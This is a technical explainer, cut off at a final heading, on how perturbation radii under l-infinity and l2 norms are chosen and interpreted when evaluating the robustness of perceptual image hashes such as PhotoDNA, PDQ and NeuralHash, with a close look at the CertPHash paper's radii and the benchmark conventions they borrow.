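# Choosing perturbation radii for l-infinity and l2 threat models in image hashing robustness evaluations

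## Perceptual hashes and perturbation radii

A perceptual hash is a short code computed from an image so that visually similar images get similar codes. An online platform, or a child-protection organisation that works with it, hashes a known illegal image once and stores the code in a database. When somebody uploads a picture, the platform hashes it and looks for a stored code close to the new one. This method finds only copies of known images, so companies searching for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) run it alongside classifiers and behavioural signals, according to *Understanding CSAM detection* (2026) by the Tech Coalition, an industry group.

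A perceptual hash has to stay nearly the same when somebody compresses a picture, resizes it or adds a logo, but differ for a different picture. Ordinary file hashes cannot do this. Farid (2021), in *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing*, gives the example of MD5, which turns any file into 128 bits. Making the first letter of that paper's title lowercase changes the MD5 code beyond recognition. Changing one pixel of a photograph has the same effect, so MD5 is very good at avoiding false matches but very easy to evade.

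Farid builds a simple perceptual hash to show the principle. It cuts the image into a 6×6 grid of blocks and records the average red, green and blue in each block, giving a list of 108 numbers. It compares two images by measuring the distance between their lists. Most deployed hashes go through the same stages of preprocessing, extraction and comparison, with better choices at each stage.

Three of them recur in the robustness literature.

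PhotoDNA, from 2009, is the oldest. Microsoft says it converts the image to greyscale, lays a grid over it and assigns a number to each small square. The hash has 144 numbers. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar et al., 2024) gives its length as 1,152 bits, or eight bits per number. Facebook adopted PhotoDNA in 2010, Twitter in 2011 and Google in 2016.

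PDQ is Facebook's hash for photographs. The company released the code in 2019 so that smaller firms and non-profits could use it and exchange hashes (Davis and Rosen, 2019, *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*). PDQ shrinks a greyscale version of the image and applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the picture as a sum of coarse and fine brightness waves. It keeps a 16×16 block of coefficients for the coarse waves and writes a 1 for each coefficient above the median and a 0 for each of the others, which gives a 256-bit hash.

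NeuralHash, which Apple announced in 2021, uses a neural network to extract features from an image and condenses them into a 96-bit hash. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Technology Summary* shows a colour photograph and its black-and-white version with the same hash. Apple planned to compare hashes on people's own devices as they uploaded photographs to iCloud, but withdrew the plan after heavy criticism. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) reports that NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, with no stated purpose, and that PhotoDNA's users include the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and hundreds of technology companies.

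### Match, evasion and collision

Write f(x) for the hash of an image x, and D for a distance between two hashes. Two images x and z match when

D(f(x), f(z)) ≤ Δ

where Δ is the match threshold, the largest distance at which the images still count as the same. The notation follows Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CertPHash*, a paper from the USENIX Security conference that presents the first perceptual hash with provable robustness guarantees. For PDQ and NeuralHash, D is the number of bits in which the two codes differ (the Hamming distance). For PhotoDNA it is the sum of the absolute differences between the 144 pairs of numbers (the l1 distance). On strings of zeros and ones the two definitions coincide.

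Yang and colleagues take their matching thresholds from earlier studies: 90 for PDQ, 20 for NeuralHash and 1,800 for PhotoDNA. At these thresholds, two codes still match if they differ in up to 35% of their bits for PDQ, up to 21% of their bits for NeuralHash, or by an average of up to 12.5 per number for PhotoDNA.

We can't infer from this what platforms do. Microsoft has disclosed neither the distance nor the threshold it applies to PhotoDNA, and some researchers use Euclidean distance with a threshold of 150 to 175 instead. The discrepancy is clearer for PDQ. Its developers reported a distance of 30 or less as a good sign of a confident match, according to *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019), an early outside test of the algorithm. A threshold of 90 is three times that limit, and two unrelated PDQ codes should differ in about 128 bits by chance.

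A matching system can fail in two directions. Let δ be a perturbation, that is, a list of the amounts by which somebody changes each pixel value. Evasion means that a changed copy of a known image no longer matches it:

D(f(x), f(x + δ)) > Δ

Collision means that two different images match. It can happen by chance between untouched pictures, but robustness evaluations look at the case in which a perturbation brings it about. The images x and z start out as a non-match, and then

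D(f(x), f(z + δ)) ≤ Δ

Evasion lets a known illegal image past the filter. A collision gets a harmless image flagged, and large numbers of collisions could overwhelm the people who review matches. Yang and colleagues point out that if the platform also keeps a list of permitted images, a collision with an entry on that list would let an illegal image through.

Raising the threshold Δ makes evasion harder, because the hash has to move further to avoid a match, and makes collision easier, because the hash can match from further away. Farid describes this as a tension between resilience and distinctiveness that each service has to settle for itself. A robustness figure therefore applies only to the threshold at which it was measured, and finding no evasion at a given radius for PDQ at Δ = 90 is little evidence of how PDQ behaves at Δ = 30.

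### Pixel values, norms and radii

In an ordinary digital image, each pixel value is a whole number from 0 to 255, and a colour pixel has three of them, for red, green and blue. Researchers usually divide these values by 255 so that they run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). One step, or grey level, is then 1/255, about 0.0039. A change of up to 8/255 is up to eight grey levels, so it can move a value of 128 to anywhere from 120 to 136.

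To say how large a whole perturbation is, one needs a rule that boils all its entries down to a single number. Such a rule is a norm, and two of them dominate this literature:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any pixel value. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes over all n pixel values.

Take a greyscale image of four pixels with the values 120, 64, 200 and 31, and suppose that an edit turns them into 122, 63, 200 and 33. The perturbation is (+2, −1, 0, +2). Its l-infinity norm is 2 grey levels, or 2/255 ≈ 0.0078 on the scaled image. Its l2 norm is √(4 + 1 + 0 + 4) = 3 grey levels, or 3/255 ≈ 0.0118. Two other perturbations of the same image show how the norms come apart:

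| Change to the four pixels, in grey levels | l-infinity norm | l2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| +2, −1, 0, +2 | 2 | 3 |
| +3, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 |
| +2, +2, +2, +2 | 2 | 4 |

The first edit has the same l2 norm as a change of three grey levels to one pixel, and the same l-infinity norm as a change of two grey levels to every pixel. The l2 norm grows with the area of the edit because it sums the squared changes over all pixels, while the l-infinity norm does not depend on how many pixels change.

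A threat model defines what an adversary may do. Here it consists mainly of a norm and a radius ε. The adversary may replace an image x only with an image x + δ where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The permitted images form a ball around x, which in l-infinity is a box because each value has its own interval. Yang and colleagues also make the cautious assumption that the adversary has full knowledge of the network and its threshold.

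A small l-infinity or l2 radius covers faint changes to the pixels of an image that otherwise stays in place, so it excludes many everyday edits. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is unnoticeable, but it changes some values along every sharp edge by a hundred grey levels or more. Rotation and cropping cause even larger changes. Yang and colleagues test such edits separately, as ordinary transformations that a useful hash should survive, and do not try to certify robustness to them.

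Madden and colleagues also limit image distortion to an "L2" of 0.1, but they normalise the norm per pixel before applying the limit. Their 0.1 is therefore a different amount of change from an unnormalised l2 radius of 0.1, and readers can't tell from the number alone which norm was used.

### Attack tests and certificates

Once norm and radius are fixed, the question about evasion is how far the hash can move in the worst case:

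m = max D(f(x), f(x + δ)) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

If m is at most Δ, no permitted perturbation breaks the match. For a neural network, we can't find m by checking every image in the ball, because there are infinitely many, but there are two ways to approximate it.

An attack test searches the ball for a perturbation that moves the hash a long way, and the largest distance it finds is a lower bound on m. If that distance exceeds Δ, the perturbation evades matching. If it doesn't, a better search might still find a perturbation that does. A certificate proves an upper bound on m. When that bound is at most Δ, the match holds for every perturbation in the ball.

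Random noise can miss an evasion that lies within the radius. Suppose a hash is the average brightness of an image, the match threshold is 5 grey levels, and the l-infinity radius is 8 grey levels. A tester takes a mid-grey image of 28×28 pixels and randomly moves each of the 784 pixels up or down by 8. The changes nearly cancel, so the average typically moves by about 8/√784, or 0.3 grey levels. The tester could repeat this a thousand times without seeing an evasion. But brightening every pixel by 6 is also within the radius, and it moves the average by 6, which breaks the match.

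If the l-infinity radius is lowered to 5 grey levels, none of the 784 pixel changes is larger than 5, so their average cannot be larger than 5 either. This certifies the match for every picture and every perturbation within that radius. In l2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the average moves by at most ‖δ‖₂/√784, so the match is safe up to an l2 norm of 5 × 28 = 140 grey levels, or about 0.55 on the scaled image. The same hash with the same threshold thus has a certified radius of 5/255 ≈ 0.02 in l-infinity and 0.55 in l2, but the larger number does not by itself mean a stronger guarantee.

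The certified bound is exact for the toy hash but usually not for a deep network, because the proof technique overestimates how far the output can move. As a result, some images have neither a known successful attack nor a proof of safety. In *CertPHash*, for instance, an adversarially trained comparison network was certified on 0.01% of its test images at 8/255, but this does not mean that an attack succeeds on the other 99.99%. Yang and colleagues report the certified no-evasion rate (CNER), the share of test images with a proof at a given radius, which is a lower bound on the true share of safe images.

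A certificate doesn't cover perturbations even slightly outside its radius, and it applies to another norm only where that norm's ball fits inside the certified one. Testers can run attacks at any radius and in any norm. The choice of radius therefore matters much more for a certificate, because evaluators have to pick it at the start, whereas in an attack study they often measure it at the end.

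### The CertPHash grid

Yang and colleagues chose four radii for each norm and used them for both training and verification, so a network trained at 1/255 was also verified at 8/255. They trained the networks to imitate PhotoDNA or PDQ, and the training included a proven bound on how far the hash can move. The certificates apply to these networks, not to PhotoDNA or PDQ themselves.

| Test images | Size | Pixel values per image | l-infinity radii | l2 radii |
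|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (everyday photographs) | 64×64, colour | 12,288 | 1/255, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 | 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 28×28, greyscale | 784 | 1/255, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 | 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 |

A further experiment on celebrity portraits and sexually explicit pictures, again at 64×64, uses the l-infinity radii only.

The images are tiny. In Farid's example, a modest 12-megapixel camera produces colour pictures of 3000×4000 pixels, or 36 million values, nearly three thousand times as many as in a COCO thumbnail. Both datasets use the same grid of radii, although a COCO thumbnail has about sixteen times as many values as a digit image. This matters little for the l-infinity radii, which give each value the same allowance in either dataset. An l2 radius of 0.2, however, limits the total change across all the values in an image, of which there are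 784 in a digit image and 12,288 in a COCO thumbnail.

*CertPHash* does not justify its choice of radii beyond calling the l-infinity and l2 settings "commonly adopted". Using common settings lets people compare one network with another. But a platform that wants to know whether its filter would withstand attacks needs to know why the l-infinity limit is eight grey levels rather than three or thirty, why the l2 limit is 0.2, and what a proof at those radii would rule out.

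## What each radius allows in an image

A 64×64 colour image, the size of the COCO images in *CertPHash*, is a list of 12,288 numbers, so we can treat it as a point in 12,288-dimensional space. A perturbation is a step away from that point. The images within an l-infinity radius fill a cube around the point. An l2 radius limits the straight-line length of the step, so the permitted images fill a sphere.

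With only two pixel values, the cube of radius 1 is a square that reaches from −1 to 1 in each direction, and the sphere of radius 1 is a circle that touches the square at the middle of each side. The corners of the square lie outside the circle, √2 ≈ 1.41 from the centre. With three values the corners lie √3 ≈ 1.73 from the centre, and with n values they lie √n from it, while the middles of the faces stay at distance 1. With 12,288 values, the corners are about 111 times as far from the centre as the middles of the faces.

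### Converting between the norms

Let d be the number of pixel values. No single change is larger than the l-infinity norm, so

‖δ‖₂² = δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d² ≤ d · ‖δ‖∞²

Taking square roots, and adding the obvious fact that the whole step is at least as long as its largest part, gives

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞

The l2 norm reaches its upper limit of √d · ‖δ‖∞ when every value changes by the same amount, up or down, which puts the perturbation at a corner of the cube. It reaches its lower limit when only one value changes.

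For other lp norms the factor is d^(1/p). Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) traced a training failure to this factor in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*. In these networks, the l-infinity size of a perturbation cannot grow as it passes through the layers. Earlier training runs temporarily replaced the l-infinity distance with a smoother lp distance, and the paper shows that each layer can then magnify a perturbation by up to d^(1/p). With p = 8 and 5,120 values per layer, that is a factor of about 2.9, which compounds from layer to layer.

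For a 64×64 colour image, √d is about 110.9. An l-infinity radius of 1/255 therefore allows perturbations with an l2 norm of up to 110.9/255 ≈ 0.43, and a radius of 8/255 allows l2 norms of up to 3.48. Dividing an l2 norm by √d gives the RMS change, the typical change per value. An l2 radius of 0.05 corresponds to an RMS change of 0.12 grey levels, and one of 0.2 corresponds to 0.46. *CertPHash* gives only the radii; the conversions here and in the tables below follow from the definitions of the norms.

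Engineers often express distortion as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the RMS change with the full range of pixel values on a logarithmic scale:

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / RMS change in grey levels)

PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher value means a smaller change. Halving the RMS change adds about 6 dB. A change of one grey level counts the same in a clear sky as in a hedge, so PSNR measures the size of a change, not how easily people see it.

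For a 64×64 colour image, the eight radii have these limits:

| Radius | Largest change to one value, in grey levels | Largest l2 norm | Largest RMS change, in grey levels | Lowest PSNR, in dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity 1/255 | 1 | 0.43 | 1 | 48.1 |
| l-infinity 2/255 | 2 | 0.87 | 2 | 42.1 |
| l-infinity 4/255 | 4 | 1.74 | 4 | 36.1 |
| l-infinity 8/255 | 8 | 3.48 | 8 | 30.1 |
| l2 0.05 | 12.75 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 66.9 |
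| l2 0.1 | 25.5 | 0.1 | 0.23 | 60.9 |
| l2 0.15 | 38.25 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 57.4 |
| l2 0.2 | 51 | 0.2 | 0.46 | 54.9 |

The smallest l-infinity radius allows an RMS change more than twice as large as the largest l2 radius does. Only the corners of the smallest l-infinity cube reach that maximum, but a typical perturbation from the cube also lies outside the largest l2 sphere. If each of the 12,288 changes is drawn uniformly at random between −1 and +1 grey level, the RMS change is about 0.58 grey level and the l2 norm is about 0.25.

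The comparison reverses for single values. An l2 radius of 0.2 lets one value move by 51 grey levels, over six times the limit at 8/255. Neither shape contains the other. The largest cube that fits inside the l2 sphere of radius 0.2 has a radius of 0.46/255, less than half the smallest l-infinity radius of 1/255. The largest sphere that fits inside the cube of radius 8/255 has an l2 radius of 8/255 ≈ 0.031, which is below the smallest l2 radius of 0.05. At this image size, a proof at the largest radius in one norm therefore does not establish even the smallest radius in the other, so anyone who wants both guarantees needs two proofs.

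### Spending an l2 radius

An l2 radius of 0.2 is 51 grey levels, so the squared changes to an image's values can sum to at most 51², or 2,601. This allows a change of one level in 2,601 values, two levels in 650 values, or five levels in 104 values. Alternatively, a single pixel could brighten by 29 levels in each of its three colours.

When images are stored with 8 bits per value, every change is a whole number of levels, so each changed value adds at least 1 to the squared l2 distance in grey levels. An l2 radius of 0.2 therefore lets at most 2,601 of the 12,288 values change, and the other 79% must stay exactly as they were. At an l2 radius of 0.05, at most 162 values can change, so about 99% stay fixed. An l-infinity radius of 1/255 lets every value change by one level at once.

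The RMS figures in the table instead describe a perturbation of the same size that changes all 12,288 values, each by a fraction of a grey level. This is possible only if the hash network receives fractional values, for example when software has shrunk a larger picture and not yet rounded the result.

### Rounding error as a yardstick

Rounding gives a sense of how small the l2 radii are. When a program shrinks a photograph, each new pixel value is a weighted average of old ones, such as 131.37, and saving the result as an 8-bit image rounds this to 131. This rounding is a perturbation with an l2 norm, though nobody would call it an attack.

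The usual model treats each rounding error as a random number spread evenly between −0.5 and +0.5 grey level. Its mean square is 1/12, so the squares of 12,288 errors add up to about 1,024. The l2 norm is the square root of that sum, about 32 grey levels, or 0.125 on the scaled image.

Rounding pixel values to whole grey levels is typically enough on its own to move a 64×64 colour image further than the l2 radii of 0.05 and 0.1 allow, and most of the way to 0.15. In l-infinity, rounding changes each value by at most half a grey level, so it stays well within even the 1/255 radius.

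The model rests on a few assumptions:

- The values have fractional parts before rounding, and these are spread evenly. An image that already consists of whole numbers has no rounding error at all.
- The errors in different pixels are mostly unrelated. If they are fully independent, the l2 norm nearly always falls within half a grey level of 32. In a picture with large areas of one flat colour, thousands of pixels share the same error, and the norm could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.22.
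- No values lie outside the range from 0 to 255, where a program would have to clip them as well as round them.

The first assumption fails for much of a handwritten digit image, because most of the image is plain black background with nothing to round.

A network certified at a radius of 0.1 will very probably tolerate a rounding error of 0.125, because rounding errors point in an arbitrary direction and the certificate covers even the worst direction. But the certificate doesn't guarantee this. An evaluator who wants it to cover the difference between a rounded and an unrounded copy of the same thumbnail needs an l2 radius of at least 0.125 under this model, or about 0.22 to cover every possible case.

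### The same radius at different sizes

A fixed l2 radius limits the combined change to all pixel values, so each value can change less on average in a larger image. The next table uses the same arithmetic to show how much less at five image sizes. The last column applies the rounding model under the assumptions above.

| Image | Pixel values | RMS change at l2 0.2, in grey levels | l2 norm of brightening everything by one level | l2 norm of rounding |
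|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28×28, greyscale | 784 | 1.82 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 64×64, colour | 12,288 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| 100×100, colour | 30,000 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| 512×512, colour | 786,432 | 0.06 | 3.48 | 1.00 |
| 3000×4000, colour | 36,000,000 | 0.0085 | 23.5 | 6.8 |

An l2 radius of 0.2 allows about four times as much change per value in a digit image as in a COCO thumbnail. In RMS terms, the smallest l2 radius on the digits (0.05, or 0.46 grey level) is about equal to the largest one on the photographs. A table that lists both datasets under "0.2" compares a strict test on the digits with a lenient one on the photographs. The relation between the two norms also differs between the datasets. For a digit image √d is 28, so the corners of the l-infinity cube of radius 1/255 lie at an l2 distance of 0.11, and a certificate at l2 0.15 covers the whole cube. No l2 radius in the grid comes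 close to covering the cube for the COCO thumbnails.

Enlarging an image from 64×64 to 512×512 multiplies the number of values, d, by 64 and √d by 8. A smooth change with a fixed RMS, such as a slight brightening, therefore has eight times the l2 norm at the larger size, although it looks like the same edit. In a full 12-megapixel photograph stored as an 8-bit file, an l2 radius of 0.2 allows at most 2,601 of the 36 million values to change by one grey level. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) uses a majority vote over noisy copies of the image to prove an l2 radius for a match decision. That radius is also hard to interpret without the image size.

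One remedy is to divide the l2 norm by √d, where d is the number of pixel values, before reporting it. Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021) do this when testing several perceptual hashes in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*. They point out that changing each pixel by 1% gives different norms at different image sizes, although the visual effect is similar. So they fix a size-independent limit and multiply it by d^(1/p), which is √d for p = 2, to get the limit for each image. Their "L2 perturbation per pixel" is an RMS change on a scale from 0 to 1.

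This makes their numbers look closer to those in *CertPHash* than they are. Jain and colleagues report that a per-pixel L2 perturbation of 0.10 was enough to evade PDQ for 73.4% of the attacked images at a match threshold of 90. Yang and colleagues cite the result as an l2 perturbation "of just radius 0.10". But 0.10 per pixel is an RMS change of 25.5 grey levels, with a PSNR of 20 dB. On a 64×64 colour image, its unnormalised l2 norm would be about 11, which is about 55 times the largest l2 radius in the *CertPHash* grid. A certificate at 0.2 therefore covers only a small fraction of this attack's distance, though a reader comparing 0.2 with 0.10 might conclude that it covers twice that distance.

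The l2 norms in *CertPHash* are evidently plain norms, not per-pixel (RMS) values. For evasion attacks on an undefended COCO network, Yang and colleagues report an average l2 norm of 3.713 and an average l-infinity norm of 0.033 for the same perturbations. An RMS change can never exceed the largest change, so 3.713 cannot be an RMS value.

The ratio of 3.713 to 0.033 is 112.5, slightly above the limit of 110.9 for a 64×64 colour image. Rounding could account for the excess, because 0.033 may stand for anything up to 0.0335, but then nearly every pixel value would have to change by the same amount. On 100×100 colour images the limit would be 173 and the ratio would be unremarkable. In the artifact appendix, which explains how to run the code, Yang and colleagues tell users to put the COCO images in a folder named "coco100x100", but the paper describes COCO images resized to 64×64. The folder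 may hold the files before resizing. If the code did apply its l2 radii at 100×100, though, a radius of 0.2 would mean an RMS change of 0.29 grey level instead of 0.46.

### Before or after the hash resizes the image

Most perceptual hashes begin by shrinking the picture, so you can measure a perturbation in either the uploaded file or the small image that the rest of the algorithm works on. The adversary edits the file, but a certificate for a network with 64×64 inputs applies to perturbations of the small image.

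Take a hash that shrinks a 512×512 picture to 64×64 by averaging blocks of 8×8 pixels, and consider what happens to three edits of the large picture:

- Brightening every pixel by one grey level carries over unchanged. The l-infinity norm stays at 1/255 and the RMS change at one grey level, but the l2 norm drops from 3.48 to 0.43 because there are fewer values.
- Independent random noise mostly averages out. Its RMS change falls to an eighth and its l2 norm to a sixty-fourth.
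- A fine checkerboard that alternately adds and subtracts the same amount disappears completely, however strong it was.

A radius measured on the thumbnail therefore allows some large edits to the original image. Random noise with an l2 norm of 12.8 on the 512×512 original has a norm of about 0.2 on the thumbnail.

If the thumbnail is made by block averaging, a certificate for the thumbnail also gives one for the original file. An average of changes that are each at most ε is itself at most ε, so a proof at 8/255 on the thumbnail holds at 8/255 on the large picture. For l2, the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so averaging 8×8 blocks divides the l2 norm by at least 8. A proof at 0.2 on the thumbnail therefore holds at 1.6 on the 512×512 picture. Other resizing methods need their own calculation. Bicubic resizing, for instance, gives some neighbouring pixels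 negative weights, so it can make the largest change slightly larger.

Rounding between the resize and the hash complicates the l2 case further. The l-infinity proof still holds, because two values at most eight grey levels apart are still at most eight apart after rounding. But a change of a tenth of a grey level can make a value round to a different whole number, which increases the l2 norm. If every value in a thumbnail rises by a tenth of a level and the fractional parts are evenly spread, about one value in ten jumps by a whole level, and the l2 norm grows from 0.04 to 0.14. An l2 proof that starts from the rounded thumbnail therefore can't be extended to the original file using the factor of 8 alone.

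Jain and colleagues give an example of a guarantee measured after resizing. The version of pHash they examine, an older relative of PDQ, shrinks the picture to a 32×32 greyscale image, applies the discrete cosine transform and keeps 64 of the coefficients as real numbers. The transform preserves lengths, and dropping coefficients can only shorten a vector, so the Euclidean distance between the original and perturbed hashes is at most the l2 norm of the perturbation to the 32×32 image. Evading a match threshold T therefore takes a perturbation to that image with an l2 norm of at least T.

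Their lowest threshold for this hash is 0.6. Spread over 1,024 values, that is an RMS change of about 4.8 grey levels, roughly ten times what an l2 radius of 0.2 allows in a COCO thumbnail. The guarantee needs no training and holds for every image, but it does not extend to the ordinary pHash or to PDQ. Those hashes reduce each coefficient to a single bit, which can flip after a tiny change if the coefficient is near the median.

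### The scale of the pixel values

A radius also depends on the scale of the network's input pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, every radius is 255 times as large. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), which certifies image classifiers, reports its l-infinity radii on the 0 to 255 scale, so a radius of 2 there corresponds to 2/255 in *CertPHash*.

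Standardisation is easier to overlook. Many image networks first subtract a mean from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation s. Subtracting the mean doesn't affect a perturbation, because it shifts the original and the changed image equally, but dividing by s turns a change of ε into a change of ε/s. With s = 0.25, a limit of 8/255 on the image becomes about 0.125 on the standardised input. Somebody who applies 8/255 directly to the standardised input has therefore tested only 2/255 on the image, which is two steps lower on the grid.

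Standardising three colour channels with different standard deviations turns the l-infinity cube into a box with unequal sides, which one radius per channel can describe. It turns the l2 sphere into an ellipsoid, which no single l2 radius describes exactly.

auto_LiRPA, the library that Yang and colleagues use for training and evasion checks, doesn't prevent this mistake. It computes guaranteed output ranges for neural networks, and the user specifies the perturbation by attaching a norm and a radius called eps to the input. The library applies eps to the input values as given, so anyone who standardises the image first has to rescale eps too.

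The commands in the *CertPHash* appendix suggest that pixel values run from 0 to 1. One command trains a COCO network with eps set to 0.0078 and saves it in a folder whose name ends in "ep2", which fits 2/255 ≈ 0.00784. Another checks a network at 0.0312, which the appendix describes as 8/255. The commands do not rule out that the code standardises the images before applying these radii. If it did so without rescaling the radii, the true radii in the image would be the published ones multiplied by the standard deviation s, and therefore smaller.

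The value 0.0312 is also slightly too small: 8/255 is about 0.03137, and 0.0312 is only 7.96 grey levels. The half-percent shortfall hardly matters for fractional inputs. For a thumbnail made of whole grey levels, however, the proof covers changes of up to seven levels but not the intended eight. The instructions in auto_LiRPA's *Reproducing Our NeurIPS 2020 Paper* avoid the problem by writing 1/255 as 0.003921568627451.

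## Where the customary values come from

The l-infinity radii in *CertPHash* are familiar from research on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Besides the MNIST digits, that research often uses two collections of test images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 contains 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and ships. ImageNet is a much larger collection, and networks usually receive its photographs at 224×224 pixels. Each collection has its own customary radii, and researchers gave reasons for only some of them.

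### One grey level

The earliest reason for the customary values was the precision of stored images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out that an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. If every pixel value changes by less than that, they argue, a classifier has no good reason to change its answer. The argument also leads to the l-infinity norm, because storage precision limits each value separately and the norm measures the largest change to any single value.

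The paper also explains why such small changes can matter. Suppose part of a network computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the average size of a weight is m. If each value can change by ε, the sum can change by up to εmn. Doubling the width and height of an image quadruples n, so the same l-infinity radius can change the sum four times as much, unless the weights shrink to compensate. In a hash that averages the brightness of all pixels, the weights do shrink, so its certified l-infinity radius doesn't depend on image size.

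The paper's best-known example changes the decision of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, with ε = 0.007. According to the caption, this is the smallest 8-bit step, or one grey level, after GoogLeNet converts the pixels. The converted range is nearly two units wide, whereas on pixel values from 0 to 1 the same ε would be 1.8 grey levels.

For MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues use a radius of 0.25, or about 64 grey levels, for a different reason. Each pixel of a digit image is essentially either ink or no ink, so a classifier should cope with values that vary within a range of width 0.5, and people can still read the altered digits easily. For CIFAR-10, they use 0.1 on preprocessed images with a standard deviation of about 0.5, and give no reason.

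The storage argument supports only one of the four l-infinity radii in *CertPHash*, 1/255, and only barely. The argument covers changes smaller than one grey level, but 1/255 is a whole level, and a change of that size survives saving the file.

### Eight, four and two

Later papers kept the l-infinity norm but chose other radii. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) limits the perturbation's l-infinity norm "as done by Goodfellow et al.", and contrasts this with earlier work that searched for the smallest perturbation that fools a classifier. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) shows results at radii of 16 and 32 grey levels, two and four times the largest radius in *CertPHash*.

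The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes that a larger ε makes a wrong classification more likely but also makes the change easier for a person to notice. This trade-off does not determine a specific value for ε.

The 8/255 convention for CIFAR-10 goes back to Madry, Makelov and colleagues' *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They trained classifiers on perturbed images, with a radius of 8 grey levels for CIFAR-10 and 76.5 grey levels (0.3 of the pixel range) for MNIST. They present both radii as experimental settings, without deriving them from human vision or storage precision.

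Zhang and colleagues, who certify CIFAR-10 classifiers at 8/255, list this radius as a "commonly used" value and compare it with a measure of how far apart the classes are. In CIFAR-10, any two images with different labels differ by more than 54 grey levels in at least one pixel value. Boxes with a radius of up to 27 levels around two such images can't overlap, so it is possible for a classifier to be correct at every point in every box. For MNIST, the corresponding limit on the radius is 94 levels, and the customary radius is 76.5.

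This comparison shows that 8/255 is not too large for the task, but 20/255 would pass the same test. It rules out some radii but doesn't show why people settled on 8/255.

Certified training also uses smaller values. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, train and certify at 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and at 0.2 on MNIST, without explaining either number. They would like to cover all visually indistinguishable images, but this depends on human perception and is hard to define rigorously, so they use the l-infinity norm as the most popular alternative. They concede that lp distances do not adequately measure perceptual similarity.

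RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues described in 2021, uses the usual radius of 4/255 for ImageNet, and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) adopts 4/255 because it is "commonly used for image data", and cites RobustBench. The paper applies this ImageNet radius to medical scans and microscope images shrunk to 32×32 pixels, the size of CIFAR-10 images, though neither radius originated in biomedical imaging.

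Their results suggest that such values last partly because they help rank networks. At 4/255, their ordinary classifiers were right on at most 0.04% of attacked images, while the ones they trained for robustness were right on 57% to 74%. A radius at which every network withstood the attacks, or none did, would not separate them.

### Customary l2 radii

There is less agreement on l2 radii, and image size matters much more. Madry and colleagues tested their l-infinity-trained MNIST classifier against l2 perturbations. It stayed quite accurate even at a radius of 4.5, but they warn that perturbations of that size could confuse people too. A radius of 4.5 is therefore a rough upper limit for digit images, and it is more than 22 times the largest l2 radius in *CertPHash* for images of the same size.

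RobustBench uses an l2 radius of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and has no l2 ranking for ImageNet. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) is the standard early reference for randomised smoothing, which classifies an image by majority vote over many noisy copies of it. The paper reports ImageNet results at l2 radii from 0.5 to 3.0. Smoothing gives each image its own certified radius, so the paper could show how the share of images certified falls as the radius grows and had no need to choose a single radius.

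A smaller l2 radius is common for networks designed to limit how much they can magnify a perturbation. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) uses 36/255, or about 0.14, for both CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a 64×64-pixel version of ImageNet.

These are benchmark settings, not measurements of what people can see. The next table compares them by converting each to an RMS change and then to the l2 radius that allows the same RMS change on a 64×64 colour image.

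| Images and user of the radius | Pixel values | l2 radius | RMS change, in grey levels | Equivalent l2 radius at 64×64, colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, RobustBench | 3,072 | 0.5 | 2.30 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, Leino and colleagues | 3,072 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Leino and colleagues | 12,288 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues (smallest) | 150,528 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
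| ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues (largest) | 150,528 | 3.0 | 1.97 | 0.86 |
| MNIST, *CertPHash* (largest) | 784 | 0.2 | 1.82 | 0.79 |
| COCO, *CertPHash* (largest) | 12,288 | 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

An l2 radius of 0.5 allows seven times as much change per value on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet. Carrying the RobustBench setting over to COCO thumbnails would require an l2 radius of 1.0, five times the largest in *CertPHash*. The *CertPHash* radii for COCO are small by the standards of attack benchmarks but not unusual for certificates. They are close to what Leino and colleagues certify at the same image size, and to the low end of the smoothing results on ImageNet.

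### What CertPHash took over

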